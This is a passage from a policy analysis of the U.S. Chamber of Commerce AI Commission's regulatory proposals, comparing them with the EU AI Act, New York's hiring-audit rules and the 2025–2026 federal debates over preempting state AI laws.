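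The first two reasons are weaker than they were. In December 2023, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission published ISO/IEC 42001, which sets requirements for how an organization manages AI. Outside auditors can certify organizations against it. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that certify them. The International Association of Privacy Professionals, which the Commission had cited as the kind of body that AI lacked, now certifies AI governance professionals. ISACA, an association of technology auditors, introduced a credential in AI auditing in 2025.

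But a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 covers a company's management system, so a company could have clear policies, trained staff and regular reviews and still use a hiring tool with an impact ratio of 0.70. Auditors still have a lot of discretion in testing the tool itself. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that New York's rules let auditors decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) proposes fixed criteria for the same law, covering governance and risk assessment as well as impact ratios. These criteria would make audits more consistent, but only if other auditors adopted them.

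The worry about lenient auditors also still looks reasonable. One auditor in the New York data rated tools against various standards, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which it had failed a tool. The tools may all have been good, or employers may not have published the failures, but readers can't tell from the reports.

The Commission's argument against outside audits applies at least as strongly to self-assessment, the alternative it chose. If outside auditors have no standard for what to measure, neither do companies assessing themselves, and a company that would shop for a lenient auditor can be lenient with itself without paying one. Letting outsiders check the assessments, as the commissioners suggested, would partly solve this.

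The American Data Privacy and Protection Act, a bill that a House committee advanced in July 2022, already contained a stronger requirement. Large data holders would have had to assess potentially harmful algorithms every year, using an outside researcher or auditor where possible, and send the assessment to the FTC within 30 days. The Commission described this bill but didn't recommend its filing requirement. That seems like a missed opportunity, since New York has no central collection of audits and researchers spent hundreds of hours looking for them. An agency that received every assessment could at least compare companies and ask why some had filed nothing.

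### Who classifies the risk and who has to prove it

The commissioners acknowledged that a risk-based approach raises the question of who defines and classifies risk. A company has an incentive to rate its own system as low-risk, because a high rating brings safeguards, disclosure and delay. Nobody outside the 23 New York employers that considered themselves exempt could check whether they were right.

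The Commission's procedure does better than New York's on this point. An employer couldn't skip the assessment by declaring its screening tool harmless, because any tool in a sensitive area would need one. But the employer would still write the assessment, and the commissioners never said that an agency could overrule the risk rating if the assessment was bad. A single assessment also isn't enough, because risk can change after launch, for example when an employer starts using a tool's advisory scores to reject people automatically.

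The Commission reported a deeper objection from civil society organizations but did not answer it. These organizations thought companies' risk assessments tend to look at the companies' own operational risk. They wanted whoever develops or deploys a system to prove that it does not violate the rights of a group or of society at large.

A company can't prove that its AI system will never violate anyone's rights, just as a drug maker can't prove that a drug will never hurt anyone. But regulators can require good evidence before a product goes on sale, and several of the Commission's witnesses admired the Food and Drug Administration for doing so. The commissioners noted, however, that slow reviews can delay lifesaving treatments.

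The Commission also wanted requirements for high-risk systems before launch, so its plan differs from the civil society approach mainly on what should happen when the evidence is inconclusive. Under the civil society approach, the company would have to wait. The Commission's plan doesn't settle the matter, but its emphasis on innovation suggests the company could usually go ahead. Waiting seems the better default for a tool that rejects job applicants, because the employer can keep using recruiters in the meantime. It would be harder to justify for a system that detects strokes, where delay could also lead to deaths.

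### The EU's list of high-risk uses

The EU's AI Act starts from a list of high-risk uses in eight areas, including education and employment. The draft named particular uses within these areas, such as screening job applications and evaluating candidates, so the Commission exaggerated when it objected that the draft covered all of them. But the commissioners had a fair complaint that a use on the list was high-risk however little it affected anyone.

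The final Act of 2024 partly addressed it. Article 6(3) exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task or prepares material for a human assessment. The provider must document why it thinks the exemption applies. A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk. The interview scheduler would therefore probably be exempt, but the screening tool would not be if it used applicants' personal data to evaluate them.

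The main remaining difference is that the EU AI Act treats a listed use as high-risk unless the provider can justify an exemption, while under the AI Commission's plan, a use in a sensitive area has no rating until someone assesses it. The EU's approach gives companies less room to rate their own uses as low-risk, though it still relies on the provider's judgment at first. For hiring tools, the provider also checks its own compliance with the high-risk requirements, and the Act does not require an outside audit.

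These high-risk rules have not yet been tested in practice. They were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The new date is December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and August 2, 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. A major reason was that the technical standards companies needed were not ready. The Chamber's commission had warned about the same problem when it argued against mandatory audits. But waiting for standards also means that job applicants in Europe will go at least another 16 months without protections that the EU had already passed.

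## Coordinating agencies, national strategy and state laws

The Commission wanted existing agencies to carry out this procedure, each in its own field. The Food and Drug Administration would look at AI in medical devices, for example, and financial regulators at AI in lending. This is the collegiality pillar, and it is justified mainly by the agencies' expertise. People who have spent years regulating medical devices know which errors kill patients, and a single rule for all AI would probably leave out such details.

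The commissioners also acknowledged in their report that individual agencies "lack capacity and expertise" to deal with AI adequately, and that agencies working alone could duplicate or contradict each other. For example, if a bank uses a model to approve mortgages, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau wants to know whether rejected applicants get proper reasons, and the Department of Housing and Urban Development wants to know whether the model discriminates. If the two agencies define the system differently and ask for different tests, the bank does much of the work twice. Each agency may also assume that the other has checked whether the model predicts defaults well.

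NIST would keep definitions and standards consistent across agencies. It has a good record of getting companies, academics and officials to agree on technical standards, but it can't make a regulator adopt them. Its standards can also change with the administration. In July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its AI framework. Agencies that had built their rules on the framework would have to decide whether to change those rules too.

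### A committee like the one for foreign investment

The Commission suggested that Congress might also create a coordinating body, and cited the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) as an example of how to structure it. CFIUS reviews foreign investments in American companies for risks to national security. The Treasury Department chairs it, and the other voting members include the departments of Defense, Justice, Commerce and Energy.

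A case usually begins when the buyer and seller notify the committee of a deal, as the law requires for some kinds of investment. Treasury picks another agency with relevant expertise to help lead the case. The members have 45 days to review the deal and, if they still have concerns, another 45 to investigate. They can clear it or negotiate conditions, such as denying the foreign owner access to sensitive data. Only the president can prohibit a deal, and has 15 days to decide after the investigation ends.

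An AI committee could usefully copy the practice of naming a lead agency. If a chatbot gives both medical and financial advice, several regulators have an interest in it, and the company needs to know which one to talk to. The committee's member agencies could also agree to accept the same test results.

Most of CFIUS's power would be harder to copy. Companies cooperate with it because it can hold up a deal they want to close, and its members all apply the same test, national security. The body the Commission proposed would work on "AI standards and rules", so it would have no deal to hold up, and its members would pursue different goals under different statutes. It also couldn't give an agency legal powers that Congress had withheld. The commissioners recognized part of this problem, since they wanted every member to have enough authority and money within its own agency.

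The commission did not explain what would happen when members of an AI committee disagreed. When CFIUS members disagree, the president decides. In December 2024, they failed to agree on Nippon Steel's purchase of U.S. Steel. President Biden blocked the deal the next month, and President Trump approved a modified version in June 2025. An AI committee like this would send many technical disputes to the White House. That would be especially awkward for the FTC and the EEOC, which Congress set up to be less dependent on the president than an ordinary department.

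Biden tried a simpler version in October 2023, when his executive order on AI created a White House council to coordinate agencies' work. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. This supports the Commission's idea that Congress should create the body, because a statute stays in force when the president changes. The Trump administration has since relied on a council of agencies' chief AI officers, which deals with the government's own use of AI and has no obvious role in coordinating rules for companies.

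### Was there to be a national strategy?

The United States already had a national AI strategy of sorts when the Commission met. The National AI Initiative Act of 2020 created an office to oversee one, and another statute and two executive orders gave agencies specific tasks. The commissioners asked for more money and staff to carry out these existing requirements, not for a new strategy document. They also wanted agencies to coordinate their approach, and policies on responsible AI to be "a top priority for this and future administrations and Congresses".

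This was a sensible choice given how little agencies had done with the instructions they already had. The Stanford paper that the Commission quoted on the government's lack of capacity found that fewer than 40% of the requirements it examined could be publicly verified as implemented. It also found that 88% of the agencies it examined had not published plans identifying their legal authority over AI, even though an order to check existing law had already gone out. The second finding is a bigger problem for the Commission, because such a plan is close to the gap analysis that its method starts from. Some agencies may have done the work without publishing it.

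The Commission's remaining proposals covered workers, competitiveness and national security. For workers, it proposed better data on how AI changes jobs, more AI and mathematics in schools, easier visas for AI specialists, and help for people who lose their jobs to AI. It modeled this help on Trade Adjustment Assistance, a federal program for workers displaced by foreign trade that had stopped certifying new groups of workers in July 2022. To keep the country competitive, it recommended more investment in AI and robotics, clearer rules on which AI inventions qualify for patents, more resources for the patent office, and cooperation with governments that had flexible policies, such as those of the United Kingdom and Singapore. On national security, it wanted heavy investment in testing military AI, an international code of conduct, faster military purchasing, and defense investment open to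 companies from other NATO countries. The commissioners did not rank these proposals or estimate their cost.

The federal AI Action Plan of July 2025 is much more like a strategy document. It contains more than 90 actions under three headings (innovation, infrastructure and international policy) and names agencies to carry out many of them. That makes it easier to see who has failed to act, which was a large part of the problem in the Stanford findings. The plan shares several of the Commission's ideas, including regulatory sandboxes and better data on AI's effect on jobs. But it has far more on power plants and data centers, which the Commission barely discussed, and much less on protecting people from bad automated decisions. It also leaves out skilled immigration. Two months later, Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on many new petitions for H-1B visas, the type the Commission had wanted to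 make easier to get.

### What the Commission wrote about state laws

The commissioners never recommended preemption, in which a federal law displaces state laws on the same subject, and nothing in their recommendations would stop a state from legislating. They did dislike the patchwork of state and local laws, and they relayed complaints that conflicting requirements make compliance harder. But in a passage on government purchasing, they wanted the federal government to encourage states to adopt similar standards, so they seem to have expected states to keep setting their own. They also summarized the American Data Privacy and Protection Act without mentioning that it would have displaced many state privacy laws.

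This leaves the Commission's complaint without a remedy. If Congress passes an AI law and state laws stay in force, companies have to comply with one more law than before. The commissioners may have hoped that states would lose interest once Congress had acted, and some might, but companies couldn't rely on that.

A preemptive law can also set a floor or a ceiling for state rules. Suppose Congress gives AI developers 15 days to report a serious accident, and one state gives them three. The state's stricter deadline survives if the federal rule is a floor, but developers have 15 days everywhere if it is a ceiling. Most of the dispute in 2026 has been about which of these Congress should choose.

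### The Chamber's positions since 2023

The Chamber has gone further than the Commission on state laws but agrees with much of its general approach. In October 2023 it welcomed Biden's executive order but objected that the order's short deadlines left too little time to consult companies. Like the Commission, it wanted a risk-based framework backed by industry standards.

State legislatures became more ambitious in 2024. California's SB 1047, one of the two best-known bills, would have imposed safety duties on developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, partly because it covered models based on their size and cost, regardless of whether anyone was using them in a high-risk setting. His objection is close to the Commission's argument for regulating uses of AI.

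Colorado's AI Act, which Governor Jared Polis signed in May 2024, was much closer to what the Commission proposed. As passed, it covered important decisions in areas such as employment, housing and health care, and divided duties between developers and deployers. Deployers had to complete impact assessments and notify the people affected. Companies could defend themselves by showing that they followed the NIST framework and corrected their own violations, a provision similar to the safe harbor the Commission suggested. The legislature postponed the act in August 2025, before it took effect.

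Colorado's act is a good test of whether businesses that complain about a patchwork of state laws object to the rules themselves or to states making them. Someone who accepts the Commission's plan has little reason to object to the act's contents, as critics of SB 1047 could, and would mostly have to argue that a state was the wrong government to pass it. Required assessments may also have looked less expensive to businesses in a report than in a statute.

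In 2025 the Chamber supported a proposal in Congress to suspend state AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on July 1 to remove it from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). This was the Chamber's clearest departure from the Commission. General laws on fraud and discrimination would have stayed in force, but Congress was not offering federal AI rules to replace the suspended state laws, so the gaps the commissioners wanted lawmakers to fill would have stayed open.

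### The October 2026 testimony in New York

The Chamber's recent position is clearest in its written testimony to the New York City Council on ten AI bills. Tomkowitz (2026), who wrote the testimony, is a senior director at C_TEC, which published the Commission's report.

Much of the testimony resembles the Commission's own arguments. "Not every AI system presents the same level of risk," Tomkowitz wrote, asking for duties on narrowly defined high-risk uses. Several of the bills defined terms such as "AI model" and "chatbot" in ways that might cover routine customer service software. Some would also require companies to meet standards that did not exist yet, which was one of the Commission's main objections to mandatory audits. Where a sector already has a regulator, the Chamber wanted the city to recognize the existing requirements rather than add its own.

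The testimony also supported some of what the council wanted, including emergency planning and protection for employees who report safety concerns in good faith. It accepted the aim of making AI incidents more transparent, provided companies had time to check the facts first.

The Chamber objected most sharply to a bill that would require outside validation of an AI system before anyone could sell or deploy it. It proposed to limit the bill to high-risk applications and replace approval with "a risk-based assessment and documentation framework". The Commission's plan has a similar impact assessment, which comes first and determines whether a use is high-risk. Under the Chamber's proposal, high-risk applications would be defined first, and only those would carry obligations. That is closer to the EU's list, which the commissioners had criticized, and a company whose product isn't on the list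 would never have to look for harm. The testimony leaves open whether companies could skip the assessment, or whether anyone outside the company would see it.

The Chamber also opposed letting people sue under the new rules and paying bounties to whistleblowers, arguing that both might encourage speculative lawsuits. The Commission had made no recommendation on either. The worry about such lawsuits is reasonable, especially while the standards are vague. But federal agencies have become less willing to bring some kinds of discrimination case, and a city that bars private lawsuits must enforce its rules itself. New York's record with its hiring law gives little reason to think it would enforce the new rules well.

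Tomkowitz cited a Chamber report to claim that most small businesses in New York worry about complying with a patchwork of state AI and privacy laws. Tomkowitz then cited New York State's RAISE Act, which covers developers of the most advanced models, as a reason for the city to consider whether it needed its own bills. This matches the Commission's advice to check existing law first. The Chamber had wanted Congress to suspend state AI laws, but here it relied on one to argue against local rules.

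### Congress and the dispute over a floor

After the Senate vote, the Trump administration looked for other ways to limit state laws. An executive order of December 11, 2025 directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge the laws in court, where it still has to persuade judges. According to Broadband Breakfast, the order also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from some federal broadband money. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

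The first detailed bipartisan answer came in June. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. As Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) explains, it would displace state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but not laws on how people use or deploy them. Trahan's office listed some of the laws affected:

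- California's requirement that developers publish summaries of their training data would go.
- So would part of a California law on marking AI-generated content.
- Federal rules would take over from the safety laws for advanced models in California, New York and Illinois, though state attorneys general could enforce the federal version.

In return, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish plans for handling catastrophic risks, which the draft defines as foreseeable risks of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in property damage. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day.

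On July 23, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which covers only developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. It would bar states from adding "new substantive obligations" for AI developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On November 19, Trahan published a summary of a revised version that would make the federal requirements a minimum, so more protective state laws would remain in force. She had not released the full text by November 29, according to Broadband Breakfast.

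Senator Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, has a separate framework for the most advanced models. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argues that a federal framework could help consumers and industry, but only as "a unifying, preemptive statute".

None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. Unless both chambers pass the FRONTIER Act before the current Congress ends in January, it will expire and its sponsors will have to start again in a House with a Democratic majority.

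### One national rule or many

Supporters of a single rule argue mainly that differing state laws are costly. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, estimates that preemption would improve the federal government's finances by about $600 billion through 2035. Roughly $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. The estimate therefore depends almost entirely on how much state laws slow adoption, which CCIA assumed rather than measured. Its count of state bills is more reliable but easy to misread, because legislators enacted only 131 of the 1,134 bills introduced in 2025.

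A better argument against state rules is that a developer usually trains one model for the whole country. If California requires a certain safety test before release, the developer will probably run it on the model used nationwide, so Californians set policy for people in Ohio who can't vote in California. This is a fair objection to state rules on how companies build models, but a much weaker one to rules on how the models are used. A landlord in Denver can follow Colorado's rules on tenant screening without affecting anyone in Ohio, although a company with offices in 20 states would have more rules to track.

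Defenders of state laws reply that Congress is slow and may never offer much in exchange. Brad Carson, who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that the June draft would turn a floor into a federal ceiling and stop states from responding to new harms. He also said that states had acted on technology for two decades while Congress stalled. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but thought that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". That seems a good test, and the 2025 moratorium failed it. The June draft does better because it places real duties on large developers. But it would also remove California's rule on training data, and three years is a long wait for this technology, even if states then regain their powers.

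Neither side's preferred bill would do much about the patchwork of laws that bothered the Commission. The Commission's main American example was New York City's hiring law, which regulates how employers use AI. The June draft expressly leaves such laws in place, and the FRONTIER Act covers developers. Small businesses like those in the Chamber's testimony mostly buy AI tools and don't train models, so they would still face different rules in different places even if Congress chose a ceiling. A floor would leave large developers in a similar position, since any state could still require more. They would gain a common minimum, but they already have to meet California's requirements, and many would see little reason to lobby for another set.
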